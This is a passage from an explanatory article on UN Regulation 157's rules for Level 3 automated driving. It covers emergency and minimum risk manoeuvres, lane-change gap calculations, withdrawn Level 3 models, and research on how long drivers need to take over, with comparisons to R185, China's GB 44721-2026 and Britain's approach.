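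If a load falls from a truck 80 m ahead, the car has 2.2 seconds before it reaches the load and would need to brake at about 8 m/s². The system must then carry out an emergency manoeuvre, braking at full force if necessary or swerving where appropriate. The car may cross into another lane only if its sensors cover the front, side and rear well enough to judge the danger, if swerving is at least as safe as braking, and if no other vehicle has to slow down unmanageably. Because a fallen load is an unplanned event, the system also issues a transition demand to the driver while the car is braking.

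R157 also sets an exact threshold for when the system must avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in. The time to impact, measured as the other vehicle enters the lane, must be greater than *v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time to impact at which braking at 6 m/s² would just remove the speed difference before contact, and the 0.35 seconds appears to allow for the system's delay. Suppose a van travelling at 90 km/h moves in front of an ALKS car travelling at 130 km/h. The difference is 11.1 metres per second, so the system must avoid a collision if the time to impact is more than about 1.3 seconds, which is a gap of roughly 14 m. This duty applies only if the van keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

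These duties have limits. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who walks across its path in plain view, but above that it need only have strategies to reduce the potential for a collision. R157 allows for the possibility that the system will not avoid every crash in conditions outside those it specifies. Even then, the system must not deactivate itself, so a manufacturer cannot design a car to detect an imminent crash and return control to the driver a second beforehand.

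The driver has little to do in an emergency manoeuvre. The car only has to show a visual signal, and if the driver tries to switch the system off, it may delay doing so until the danger has passed. The system continues to operate after the manoeuvre ends, and if the car has stopped, it may later drive off again by itself. A driver watching a film might notice only hard braking and a light on the dashboard, without being asked to do anything.

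R157 thus requires the system to handle emergencies, such as a stopped car or a van cutting in, because a driver who has been allowed to look away cannot reliably respond within a second or two. The driver has to deal with foreseeable limits, such as an exit, roadworks or an approaching storm, for which some notice is possible.

Severe failures do not fit this division. R157's examples include the loss of an essential electronic control unit, a failure of the brakes or power supply, and a sudden loss of tyre pressure. After such a failure, the system may begin a minimum risk manoeuvre immediately, without the ten-second wait. The manufacturer may also change the rules on overriding and switching off the system if it declares the changes and the technical service assesses them. The driver may have to take over a damaged car with almost no notice, when the system may also be unable to drive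 it properly.

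## What the car does when the driver does not respond

A driver who has fallen asleep or collapsed may miss every stage of the warning. The car then has to stop by itself in a minimum risk manoeuvre. Unless there has been a severe failure, this manoeuvre starts no earlier than ten seconds after the transition demand. The danger depends largely on where the car stops, and this affects how fast R157 allows the system to drive.

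### How the car stops

The United Nations text requires the system to aim for braking of no more than 4 m/s². At that rate, a car takes about four seconds to stop from 60 km/h and nine seconds from 130 km/h. The system may brake harder very briefly, for example to rouse the driver with a jolt. The hazard lights must come on when the manoeuvre starts, and the car must keep prompting the driver to take over. The driver can still take over in the same ways as during the transition demand.

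R157 calls a place where the car might stop a "target stop area". Its examples are an emergency lane, the hard shoulder, the ground beside the road, the slowest lane and the car's own lane. The system must stop the car in whichever area reduces the risk most, given circumstances that include the traffic, the weather and any failures. R157 gives no formula for comparing these areas, so the manufacturer has to build the comparison into the software and satisfy the technical service that it works. National law determines who is liable if the car stops in a bad place.

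If the car cannot change lanes, it stops in its own lane. Where no markings are visible, as at the roadworks, it must follow a path suited to the road and the surrounding traffic. If the car can reach a hard shoulder that is too narrow for it, it may stop on the lane marking.

Once the car has stopped, the system switches off. The hazard lights stay on until someone turns them off, and the car must not move again without manual input. The rules on the minimum risk manoeuvre do not require the car to call for help, even though the driver may be seriously ill.

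Once the manoeuvre ends, the driver cannot reactivate the system until the engine is restarted. As worded, this also applies to a driver who takes over halfway through the stop, because the manoeuvre ends when the system switches off. R157 gives no reason for the rule. It forces a driver who missed the demand to act deliberately before looking away from the road again, but it cannot establish that the driver is fit to continue. Someone who dozed off could restart the car, pass the availability check and doze off again.

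### Stopping after a severe failure

R157 allows, but does not require, the system to skip the ten-second wait after a severe failure such as a burst tyre. The manufacturer must declare which failures will start the manoeuvre immediately.

R157 also lets the system exceed the 4 m/s² braking limit and change lanes sooner. In an ordinary fallback stop, the system must usually wait three seconds before starting a lane change, but it may start earlier if a failure or the approaching end of a hard shoulder makes that necessary.

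However, the failure may also prevent the car from changing lanes. R157 forbids a lane change if a failure limits the system's ability to perform it safely, so a car that can no longer detect traffic behind it would have to stop in its own lane. Manufacturers can reduce this risk by duplicating essential parts. Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024) explains that Drive Pilot, the company's Level 3 system, duplicates important functions such as steering, braking and electrics.

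### Why the speed limit depends on changing lanes

The 2021 UN text, which capped speed at 60 km/h, required the car to slow down inside its lane. It contained no rules on lane changes, only a heading marked "Reserved". By February 2021, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working party had a proposal to permit lane changes during a minimum risk manoeuvre. In May 2022, also according to GlobalAutoRegs, a British expert reported that the group revising R157 had been working on the lane-change requirements for systems operating above 60 km/h. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the new version the following month.

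That version raised the cap to 130 km/h, but a manufacturer may declare a maximum speed above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre. A system limited to 60 km/h or less is still permitted even if it can only stop the car in its lane.

R157 does not explain this condition, but the likely reason is the danger of stopping in a lane that other traffic is using. Suppose a driver approaching a stationary car from behind takes 1.4 seconds to react and then brakes at 3.7 m/s², two values R157 uses to calculate the room needed for a lane change. At 60 km/h, the driver needs 61 m to stop. At 130 km/h, the driver needs 227 m, or 132 m if they brake hard at 8 m/s².

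The driver directly behind an ALKS car gets some warning, because the car slows down over several seconds with its hazard lights flashing. A driver further back may be in more danger. If a lorry blocks the view and then changes lanes at the last moment, that driver may first see the stopped car from much less than 132 m away. The danger lasts as long as the car stays in the lane. R157 sets no limit on how long that can be, and if the driver is unconscious, the car stays until someone else moves it.

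A car approved for more than 60 km/h may still stop in its own lane. The system may change lanes during the manoeuvre only if doing so can be considered to minimise the risk to the occupants and other road users. In dense traffic, there may also be no gap to move into. The condition therefore only makes in-lane stops at high speed less likely.

Public evidence on how safe these stops are in practice seems weak. TÜV Rheinland's *Mercedes-Benz receives approval for highly automated driving up to 95 km/h* (2024) describes Drive Pilot's fallback as a safe emergency stop that the traffic behind can also handle. TÜV Rheinland tested the system as the technical service, so it had the data to judge whether that is true, but the announcement includes no results. Road experience is probably limited too, because few models have had Level 3 systems and a fallback stop should be rare. The case against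 stopping in a live lane therefore rests mainly on calculations like the one above.

### How much room a lane change needs

R157 allows a smaller gap for a lane change during a minimum risk manoeuvre than for an ordinary one. For example, an ALKS car travelling at 80 km/h may have to move into a slower lane where another car is approaching from behind at 130 km/h. R157 assumes that the approaching driver holds that speed for *B* seconds after the ALKS car starts to cross the lane marking, then brakes at *A* m/s² until the two speeds match. The gap between the cars must never be shorter than the distance the ALKS car covers in *C* seconds.

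If *v* is the speed of the ALKS car and Δ*v* is the difference between the two speeds, both in metres per second, the gap at the start must be at least:

Δ*v*·*B* + Δ*v*²/(2*A*) + *v*·*C*

The first term is how far the approaching car closes the gap before it brakes, the second is how far it closes the gap while braking, and the third is the distance that must remain. Here *v* is 22.2 m/s and Δ*v* is 13.9 m/s. The following results apply if the ALKS car holds its speed.

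| | Fallback stop, towards a slower lane | Ordinary lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Values of *A*, *B* and *C* | 3.7, 0.4 and 0.5 | 3.0, 0.4 and 1.0 |
| Closing distance before braking | 5.6 m | 5.6 m |
| Closing distance during braking | 26.1 m | 32.2 m |
| Distance that must remain | 11.1 m | 22.2 m |
| Gap needed | 43 m | 60 m |

The 0.4-second delay applies only if the ALKS car has already been moving sideways within its lane for at least a second, with the approaching vehicle fully in view of its sensors, so the other driver has about 1.4 seconds to react from the first visible movement. Without that second of sideways movement, *B* rises to 1.4 seconds and the fallback gap to 57 m. In a fallback stop, *B* may fall to zero if the indicator has been on for at least three seconds before the car crosses the marking, which reduces the gap to 37 m.

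The smaller gap shifts some of the risk to the driver behind, who has to brake about a quarter harder and may end up half as far from the ALKS car. The difference matters most if that driver is slow to react. If the driver reacts one second later than R157 assumes, the approaching car closes the gap by another 14 m. In the ordinary lane change, braking at 3.0 m/s² would still leave about 8 m between the cars. In the fallback stop, braking at 3.7 m/s² would no longer prevent a collision, and the driver would have to brake at more than 4.1 m/s². Most cars can easily brake that hard on a dry road, but the driver has to realise it is necessary.

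R157 also weakens the wording for fallback stops, where the system need only "aim not to" force the approaching driver to brake harder than the limit. In an ordinary lane change, it "shall not" do so. The weaker rule is reasonable if the alternative is to leave a stationary car in a fast lane. It is harder to justify in a slow traffic jam, where stopping in the lane is less dangerous, although the gap needed to change lanes there is also smaller.

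Braking before a lane change increases the gap the car needs. If the ALKS car braked at 4 m/s² for the three seconds it usually has to wait before changing lanes, its speed would fall from 80 to 37 km/h and it would need a gap of 106 m instead of 43 m. A well-designed system would therefore brake gently, or not at all, until it had changed lanes. Under R157, the system should slow down before a lane change only where appropriate, for instance to match slower traffic in the next lane. While the car is moving into a regular lane, it may not brake at more than 2 m/s² unless it has to avoid a collision or would otherwise miss its stopping place.

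If the sensors detect no vehicle in the next lane, the system must still assume that one is approaching just beyond their range. For a regular lane, R157 sets the assumed speed at 30 km/h above the speed limit, up to a maximum of 160 km/h. An ALKS car travelling at 80 km/h would need rear sensors that reach at least 87 m for a fallback lane change and 113 m for an ordinary one. For the hard shoulder, the assumed speed is at most 80 km/h, so the car needs much less room. A system that drives only in the lane beside the shoulder can therefore stop far more easily than one that must first cross a lane of fast traffic.

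The UN forum has since tightened the rules for ordinary lane changes. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary, a supplement adopted in June 2025 allows them only on roads where the system can judge and handle the speed of approaching vehicles. The summary includes no similar limit for fallback stops.

### Level 3 cars on the market

Three manufacturers brought Level 3 cars to customers between 2021 and 2024, and all three have since withdrawn them.

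| System | Where available | Highest speed | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | Japan | Below 50 km/h | Honda discontinued the car |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | Germany and the United States | 95 km/h in Germany, 60 km/h in the United States | Paused; Mercedes-Benz is developing a faster successor |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Germany | 60 km/h | BMW dropped it from the 7 Series |

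Like R157, the Japanese standards require the car to stop safely if the driver cannot take over. Japan's transport ministry approved Honda's system under a national law that took effect in April 2020 (Honda, 2020). Honda offered 100 Legend saloons for lease from March 2021 (Honda, 2021). Trend Micro gives the system's speed limit as 50 km/h.

Honda's fallback stop did more than R157 then prescribed. The car vibrated the driver's seat belt, sounded its horn and changed lanes until it reached the outermost lane or the shoulder, though it could also stop without changing lanes. Honda soon discontinued the Legend in Japan because it was closing the factory that built it, according to Carscoops (2021), so the discontinuation is weak evidence about whether Level 3 had worked.

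Drive Pilot was the first system to gain approval under the UN's requirements. DW's *Germany green lights Mercedes-Benz's hands-free design* reported that Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) initially approved it for up to 60 km/h. In December 2024, the KBA raised the limit to 95 km/h. According to TÜV Rheinland, the earlier version worked only in traffic jams and heavy traffic, while the new one could drive in flowing traffic. It still worked only behind another vehicle, above 4 °C and in the right-hand lane, which is normally next to the hard shoulder. Mercedes-Benz told Carscoops that the higher limit applied only in Germany.

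Mercedes-Benz says its car makes a controlled stop with the hazard lights on if the driver does not respond. Its announcement does not mention a lane change, but under R157 a system can be approved for speeds above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes. The company hoped to reach 130 km/h by the end of the decade.

Instead, Mercedes-Benz temporarily scrapped Drive Pilot about a year later, as Dnistran reported in January 2026 in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributed the decision to rising costs, limited usability and changes among suppliers. Company representatives told WardsAuto that engineers would work on a future Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h) and on a driverless Level 4 system.

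BMW Group (2023) had announced Personal Pilot L3 for German customers, advertising that it also worked in the dark. According to BMWBlog, it cost €5,110 and did not work in rain, at roadworks or below 3 °C. BMWBlog also reported that BMW confirmed the withdrawal after its annual conference and that the option was not popular enough to keep. heise's *Autonomous Driving* noted that BMW and Mercedes-Benz had been the only companies offering Level 3 in Germany, so the two companies' decisions apparently left German buyers without a new Level 3 car.

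R157's 60 km/h threshold probably contributed to the weak demand. A manufacturer that stays below it can avoid the cost of automatic lane changes, but its system is useful mainly in traffic jams. Going above it requires sensors that can track fast traffic approaching from behind. There were other obstacles besides speed. Mercedes-Benz crossed the threshold and still stopped offering its system, which depended on the weather and on having another vehicle in front.

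By November 2026, Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* was describing both companies as having left Level 3 for now, while driver assistance took on more tasks. The same month, the KBA approved a Mercedes-Benz system that assists the driver along a whole navigation route, including city junctions and traffic lights. The company plans to launch it in Germany in the first half of 2027 (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving*). The system covers far more kinds of road than Drive Pilot did, but it is Level 2, so the driver has to keep watching the road.

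China does not apply R157, so Chinese rules will determine how Volkswagen's planned Level 3 cars there must stop when a driver does not respond. Volkswagen has obtained a permit to test a Level 3 system in Hefei and has begun testing (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). The first customer cars, the ID. Unyx 06 and 07, should arrive in the second half of 2027, according to Carscoops' *Volkswagen's Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See* (2026).

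## How much time drivers need and who should fix it

Under R157, an ordinary fallback stop may begin no sooner than ten seconds after the transition demand. Whether ten seconds is enough depends on what the driver is expected to have done by then. Most people can look up and grip the steering wheel within a few seconds. Working out where the other cars are and how fast they are moving takes longer, and steering steadily again can take longer still.

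Regulators disagree about how to turn this into a rule. R157 sets a specific takeover time. The draft of R185, the UN's new general regulation on automated driving systems, instead let the manufacturer choose its own time and justify it in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe.

### From the first glance to steady steering

Most experiments report a "takeover time", which usually runs from the request until the driver first brakes or steers deliberately, or switches the automation off. It is easy to measure, but a driver with a short takeover time may still take over badly.

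Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) compared two warning times in *Take over!*, a simulator experiment with 32 participants who were using a tablet computer while the car drove itself. The car prompted them to take over either five or seven seconds (167 m or 233 m at the simulated 120 km/h) before it would have reached an obstacle in its lane. Participants who had only five seconds decided sooner what to do but generally handled the situation worse, so a comparison of takeover times alone would have wrongly favored the shorter warning.

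Drivers should not be in this position under R157, because it requires the system itself to brake for a blocked lane. The experiment is therefore of little use for judging whether ten seconds is enough before roadworks or an exit, but it does show that a quick response is weak evidence that the driver was ready.

Vogelpohl and colleagues (2016) separated the steps of a takeover in a simulator study for the German insurers' accident researchers. These are the times by which about 90% of heavily distracted drivers had completed each step:

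| Step | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 seconds |
| First look at the mirror and the speed display | 12–15 seconds |

The first three steps fit within R157's ten seconds, but the last does not. A driver who followed this schedule would drive for several seconds before checking the speed or what was behind the car. R157's attention test would not prevent that, because a driver can pass it by looking mainly at the road ahead.

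Drivers also need time to understand the traffic once they look at it. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips, each between one and 20 seconds long, of traffic on a three-lane road. After each clip, the participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and judged how fast each was moving relative to their own car. They placed the cars more accurately as the clips lengthened to about 7 to 12 seconds, but extra time beyond that made little difference. Their speed judgments were still improving at 20 seconds.

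Redrawing a traffic scene from memory is harder than most of what driving requires. Drivers can ignore most other cars if they only have to stay in lane behind a lorry, but not if they have to change lanes before roadworks. They then need to know how fast the car behind is approaching, which was the judgment that took longest to form.

Drivers can take even longer to regain stable control of the vehicle. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, tested drivers in a simulator where the automation switched off either at regular intervals or according to how long the driver had been looking away from the road. Drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their control of the car's sideways position. At 130 km/h, a car covers 1.3 to 1.4 km in that time. Drivers looked at the road more consistently when the switch-off was predictable, which supports giving early notice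 of a planned exit.

Merat and colleagues measured their 35 to 40 seconds from the moment the driver took over, while R157's ten seconds start with the demand, so the two figures are not directly comparable, though they are sometimes compared. Unsteady steering is also not necessarily dangerous, since a car can wander a little within its lane without threatening anyone. The result is better read as a period of weaker control after the handover, when a gust of wind or a sudden bend is more likely to cause trouble.

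In *Is take-over time all that matters?*, Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2016) tested something close to watching a film on the central display. Their 79 simulator participants wrote an email, read a news text or watched a video before taking over. These tasks hardly affected how soon the drivers were physically ready to drive, but they made the takeovers worse. A regulator who measured only the time to physical readiness would miss this effect.

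### How much drivers differ

Eriksson and Stanton (2017) argued in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* that designers relied too much on averages. They noted that most experiments had used urgent situations, although drivers will more often face routine ones, such as leaving a motorway. In their own experiment, they asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when prompted, with no emergency or time limit.

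| What the driver was doing | Fastest | Median | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the system | 2.0 seconds | 4.6 seconds | 25.8 seconds |
| Reading a newspaper | 3.2 seconds | 6.1 seconds | 21.0 seconds |

Both medians are well under ten seconds, but both of the slowest times are more than twenty seconds. The slowest response came from a driver with no other task. Under R157, the car could have started to stop long before either of the slowest drivers took over.

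These times partly reflect how quickly participants chose to act. Nobody told them to hurry, and some may have finished a sentence or adjusted the seat before taking over. R157's warning grows stronger after four seconds, which would presumably have hurried them. But the handovers that R157 leaves to the driver are more like this experiment than like a sudden obstacle.

The largest synthesis is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, in which Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies. Takeover time averaged 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to 19.8. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations, when a sound or vibration accompanied the request, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They responded more slowly if they had been holding a device or doing a visual task. The result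 for handheld devices matters because R157's rule on screens does not cover phones.

Zhang and colleagues also found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer. A rule that allows for the average plus a fixed margin therefore protects drivers least in the conditions where they are slowest. If reading a book adds two seconds to the average, the slowest drivers may need much more than two extra seconds.

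Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. *The influence of age on the take-over of vehicle control in highly automated driving* (Körber, Gold and colleagues, 2016) compared drivers aged 28 or younger with drivers aged 60 or older. The older group coped with critical situations about as well, but braked more often and harder. Older people who volunteer for a simulator experiment may be fitter than others their age, so this result may not hold for all licensed drivers.

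Traffic matters more. In *Taking over control from highly automated vehicles in complex traffic situations* (2016), Gold, Körber and colleagues tested 72 participants with varying numbers of surrounding vehicles. Traffic made takeovers slower and worse, with more collisions. A single number of seconds cannot account for this, although the car's sensors can detect how busy the road is.

### Why small experiments cannot find the slowest drivers

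A safety rule has to work for slow drivers as well as typical ones, and small experiments reveal little about the slowest. Suppose a manufacturer tests a ten-second warning on *n* drivers and all of them take over in time. If the true share of drivers who would fail is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves reasonably possible:

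*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Drivers tested, all successful | Failure rate the test cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 26 | 11% |
| 79 | 3.7% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Even if all 26 drivers succeed, the true failure rate could still be one in nine. The calculation also assumes that the participants are a random sample of the people who will use the system, which volunteers rarely are.

If the driver fails to take over by the deadline, the car stops by itself. The harm depends on how often that happens and where the car stops. A failure rate of 1% may be acceptable if the car can reach a hard shoulder, but much less so if it stops in a fast lane. The takeover time and the quality of the fallback stop therefore have to be judged together, which is one of the better arguments for a safety case.

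### Drowsy and sleeping drivers

In *Asleep at the automated wheel*, Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues (2019) studied tiredness in 60 drivers in a simulator. Some were short of sleep, and others became tired from the drive. People in the automated car showed facial signs of fatigue after 15 to 35 minutes. Manual drivers showed similar signs only if they were short of sleep, and then only after about 40 minutes.

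After a takeover request, drivers tired from the long drive switched off the automation in 2.4 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 seconds. Sleep-deprived drivers averaged 3.2 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2.1, so the spread again grew more than the average. About 30% of the sleep-deprived drivers accounted for the slower responses, while the rest reacted much like the drivers tired from the long drive. The drivers coming out of automation were also slower than manual drivers to glance at the speed display, and more likely to stay behind a braking car than to overtake it.

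Some of these drivers closed their eyes for long periods, but they were not necessarily asleep. Wörle, Metz and colleagues (2020), in *Sleep in highly automated driving*, let people sleep in a simulator and then woke them to take over. The participants responded more slowly and drove worse than when they had been awake. One reason is sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, which can last many minutes, longer than any practical transition phase.

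Under R157, if the driver sleeps through the alarm, the system falls back to a controlled stop with the hazard lights on. A driver who wakes up is a more awkward case, because grabbing the wheel and staring at the road meets the system's conditions for switching off. The driver is then driving at motorway speed a few seconds after waking.

A longer minimum time would not help, because a driver who responds early ends the transition phase early. It would be better for the car to record that the driver had been asleep and either block the handover or keep assisting for a while after it. Both options would rely on driver monitoring, whose weaknesses limit any such rule.

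### What simulators cannot show

Participants in a simulator may take over carelessly because they are in no danger, or unusually quickly because they know the experiment is about taking over. The second possibility is more worrying for a regulator. An hour-long experiment may include several takeover requests, while a commuter might go weeks without an unexpected one. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers respond faster after an earlier takeover, which suggests that experiments can underestimate how long a first, unexpected takeover takes.

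Short experiments also cannot easily reproduce months of uneventful use, even when researchers make the drive longer or duller. A driver whose car has handled the same motorway 200 times may become more absorbed in a film than someone trying the system for the first time.

*Transition to Manual: Comparing Simulator with On-Road Control Transitions* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared how long 26 drivers in a simulator and 12 drivers of a Tesla Model S on a public motorway took to resume control. The drivers on the road were generally faster, but the two sets of times were strongly correlated. This suggests that simulators are useful for comparing conditions, such as reading and watching, but less reliable for determining exactly how many seconds drivers need.

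But the Tesla's system was Level 2, so its drivers had to supervise it. People who are already watching the road should take over faster than people watching a film, which may explain some of the difference. Twelve drivers are also too few to reveal the slow responses that matter most. Data recorders in Level 3 cars could supply better evidence, but few of those cars have been sold, so the recorders have collected little data.

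### Where the ten seconds came from

R157 contains no explanation for its ten-second minimum. An informal UN working group on automated steering drafted most of the text in 2019. A public list of UN papers from that year has 70 entries for the regulation, and their titles show that governments, industry groups and a research institute shaped it. Germany submitted consolidated drafts in January. CLEPA and OICA, which represent parts suppliers and carmakers, repeatedly submitted papers on activation and driver input, including one on transition demands that the driver triggers. A Korean research institute proposed criteria for checking the driver's availability in July, and Japan submitted "ALKS requirements with justifications" in November.

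None of the 70 titles refers to an experiment on takeover times. The number may still have had experimental support, since a draft can contain a justification that its title doesn't mention, and the group had worked on automated steering before 2019. But the titles don't suggest that the group treated takeover research as a separate subject that year, as it did with following distances and driver availability.

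Ten seconds is a plausible compromise given the evidence available by then. It is more than three times the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' synthesis and longer than either warning that Gold and colleagues tested, but shorter than the 12 to 15 seconds that distracted drivers needed before they had looked at the mirror and the speed display. Negotiators may well have chosen ten as a round number that covered most physical responses, though this is inferred from the figures, not documented.

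The working papers concerned a low-speed system, and the UN kept the ten-second limit when it later raised the speed cap to 130 km/h. Ten seconds is less cautious at that speed than in a traffic jam. The car covers more road in that time, but the driver must judge traffic that closes more quickly, and a steering error carries the car out of its lane sooner.

### A UN regulation without a number

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved R185 and a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, both of which cover Level 3 and above. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), R185 falls under the 1958 Agreement, while the parallel text falls under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, China and Canada. Each party to the 1998 agreement decides separately whether to put the text into domestic law.

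Under both texts, the authority reviews the manufacturer's safety case and safety management rather than relying mainly on fixed tests. A report to the forum in March 2026, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), confirmed that the drafts relied more on these reviews and on monitoring after sale than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

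The draft applied the same approach to takeover time. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), the draft specified no minimum transition period and left the manufacturer to justify one in its safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the final amendments lists changes to the fallback requirements, the data recording specifications and many cross-references, but no minimum time. Several governments' October 2026 proposals still refer to the "time available" for a transition, so the approved version very probably keeps the draft's approach.

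Some duties apply however much time the manufacturer chooses to give the driver. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a guide by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that a system that relies on a human must verify that the person is ready before handing over control. If the person is missing or does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe and controlled state.

In a safety case for a takeover time, a manufacturer might claim that eight seconds is enough for a system that drives only in the slowest lane, next to a hard shoulder. It would argue that nearly all drivers will be ready by then and that the car can safely stop on the shoulder if a driver is not ready. Its evidence might include simulator trials with several hundred drivers, track tests of the stop, and records from earlier cars. The authority could accept the claim, ask for more evidence or reject it. If the manufacturer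 later extended the system to a fast lane, the argument about the shoulder would no longer hold, and eight seconds would need a new justification.

The weaknesses of this approach showed within months. The four governments and the European Transport Safety Council that proposed a rule on screens in October 2026 also proposed changes to how a handover starts, proceeds or fails. GlobalAutoRegs summarises these changes.

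| Problem | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| The text does not clearly define when a handover begins | Advance notice to prepare would not count as the start |
| The driver may not have time to get ready | The car would stop safely and not attempt a handover |
| The time may run out before the driver is suitably engaged | The car would end the handover, begin its fallback and tell the driver why |
| The driver may ignore the first warning | The warning would grow stronger if the driver did not re-engage within an expected time |
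| The driver may steer badly after taking over | The system would reduce its control gradually and could increase it again |

The first problem matters most for timing, because nobody can measure how long a handover lasted without knowing when it began. One manufacturer could count from a chime that signals the driver to get ready, and another from the later instruction to take the wheel. Both could report 12 seconds for very different warnings. The proposal would settle when a handover begins, and would let manufacturers give early notice without counting it as part of the handover.

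None of these proposals, as summarised, specifies a time in seconds. Even the stronger warning would come after an "expected time", whereas R157 requires it within four seconds. The five sponsors seem to accept that manufacturers will set the times, and want firmer rules about what happens when those times are too short.

In a paper for the same meeting, Britain raised the more general problem that some requirements in R185 have no specific assessment provisions and some assessment provisions correspond to no requirement. A rule that sets no fixed number depends heavily on the quality of the assessment, so these mismatches could lead two authorities to accept different evidence for the same claim.

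A guidance document should help, and the version that GlobalAutoRegs lists for November 2026 covers interactions between the system and its users, the structure of safety cases and the evidence for each requirement. The drafting group expected the forum to adopt it in March 2027. A second phase of work on the regulations begins in The Hague on 7 December 2026, with proposals due by January 2029, and its listed topics include how a driver resumes control. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), by FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, described the rules as the start of an evolving framework and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

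### China's duty to monitor the driver

China published its own mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 4 August 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and applies to passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, but not to automated parking. It replaces a recommended standard from 2024, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026).

蔺 (2026) reported for a Beijing business newspaper, in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* ("Level 3 automated driving systems must have driver takeover monitoring"), that a Level 3 system must be able to monitor the driver's ability to take over. This is the rule most relevant to takeover time. The system must also be safe to activate and leave, and the manufacturer must clearly tell users what it can do and how their own role changes.

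A fixed takeover time can give the same ten seconds to a driver who is reading a road sign and to one who is half asleep. A car that can detect the difference by monitoring the driver could warn the sleepy one earlier, or stop without attempting a handover. But "ability to take over" is a more demanding concept than R157's "availability", and no camera measures it directly.

Even with monitoring, someone must also decide how long the car should wait, because a driver the system classes as able to take over could be one who can do so within four seconds or within 15.

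China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported that China's standard fully matches the core technical content of the UN's global regulation and refines the requirements for Levels 3 and 4. China's representative had told a UN working party in January that the national rule would contain "additional and more detailed provisions", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

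China's rules are also more detailed on testing. 蔺 describes three stages: an inspection of the manufacturer's safety processes, an inspection of its safety file, and confirmatory tests by an independent body. Those tests combine track, road and simulation, and follow separate national standards for test methods. China therefore combines a manufacturer's safety case with outside tests, so regulators don't have to choose between the two.

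China's road experience with Level 3 cars is still limited. In December 2025 the industry ministry allowed two Level 3 models onto public roads. China Daily reported that Changan's model may drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congestion on certain expressways in Chongqing. The model from BAIC's Arcfox brand may drive itself at up to 80 km/h on designated highways in Beijing. Both limits are far below 130 km/h, so early results will provide little evidence about handovers at full motorway speed.

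### Britain asks whether to set a number

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a transition period long enough for the user-in-charge to prepare to take control and then do so, but leaves the length to later rules. In a call for evidence that ran from 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026, the Department for Transport asked whether those rules should specify a length and, if so, what the minimum should be. It also asked for evidence on how safely people can resume driving after disengaging from it.

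The document describes ten seconds as a "de facto international benchmark" and R157 as giving the human at least ten seconds to respond. The second description is slightly overstated, because a driver who takes the wheel early gets less time.

The Department for Transport gives the transition period a more ambitious purpose, which is for the person to regain "situational awareness" before taking control. If Britain took that literally, the experiments suggest drivers would need more than ten seconds. Lu and colleagues' participants were still getting better at judging speeds after watching the scene continuously for 20 seconds.

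Other questions in the call show why a single value may be hard to choose. The government asked whether different situations need different procedures, whether the demand should vary with the user, and whether all makes of car should present it the same way. These aims conflict to some extent. A warning that adapts to a deaf driver or dense traffic will be less uniform, but a driver in a hire car benefits if the warning works as it does in their own car.

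Under the Act, the user becomes responsible for the driving when the transition period ends, with a limited exception. A period that is too short would therefore expose users to blame before they could reasonably be ready to drive.

### The case for a fixed time

A fixed minimum is easy to check. A test engineer can start a transition demand, leave the controls alone and time how long the car waits. Any approval authority should get the same result. Consistency matters because countries recognise each other's approvals. If each authority judged the manufacturer's reasoning for itself, a company could seek approval from the most lenient one.

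A fixed number helps courts for the same reason. The DSSAD records when a demand began and when the driver took over, so a judge can compare the interval with the time set in the regulation. Without a fixed number, the parties would need to know how much time the manufacturer had justified for that model in that situation, and would probably call experts to argue about whether the justification was sound. An injured cyclist would be at a disadvantage in a dispute over a confidential safety file.

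A minimum transition time also limits how far manufacturers can shorten the transition phase to save money. At 130 km/h, cutting it from ten seconds to six means the system has 144 m less road to handle after detecting a problem, which could allow cheaper sensors or less redundancy. That saving could make a manufacturer more willing to believe, sincerely, that six seconds was enough, and small trials would rarely prove the belief wrong.

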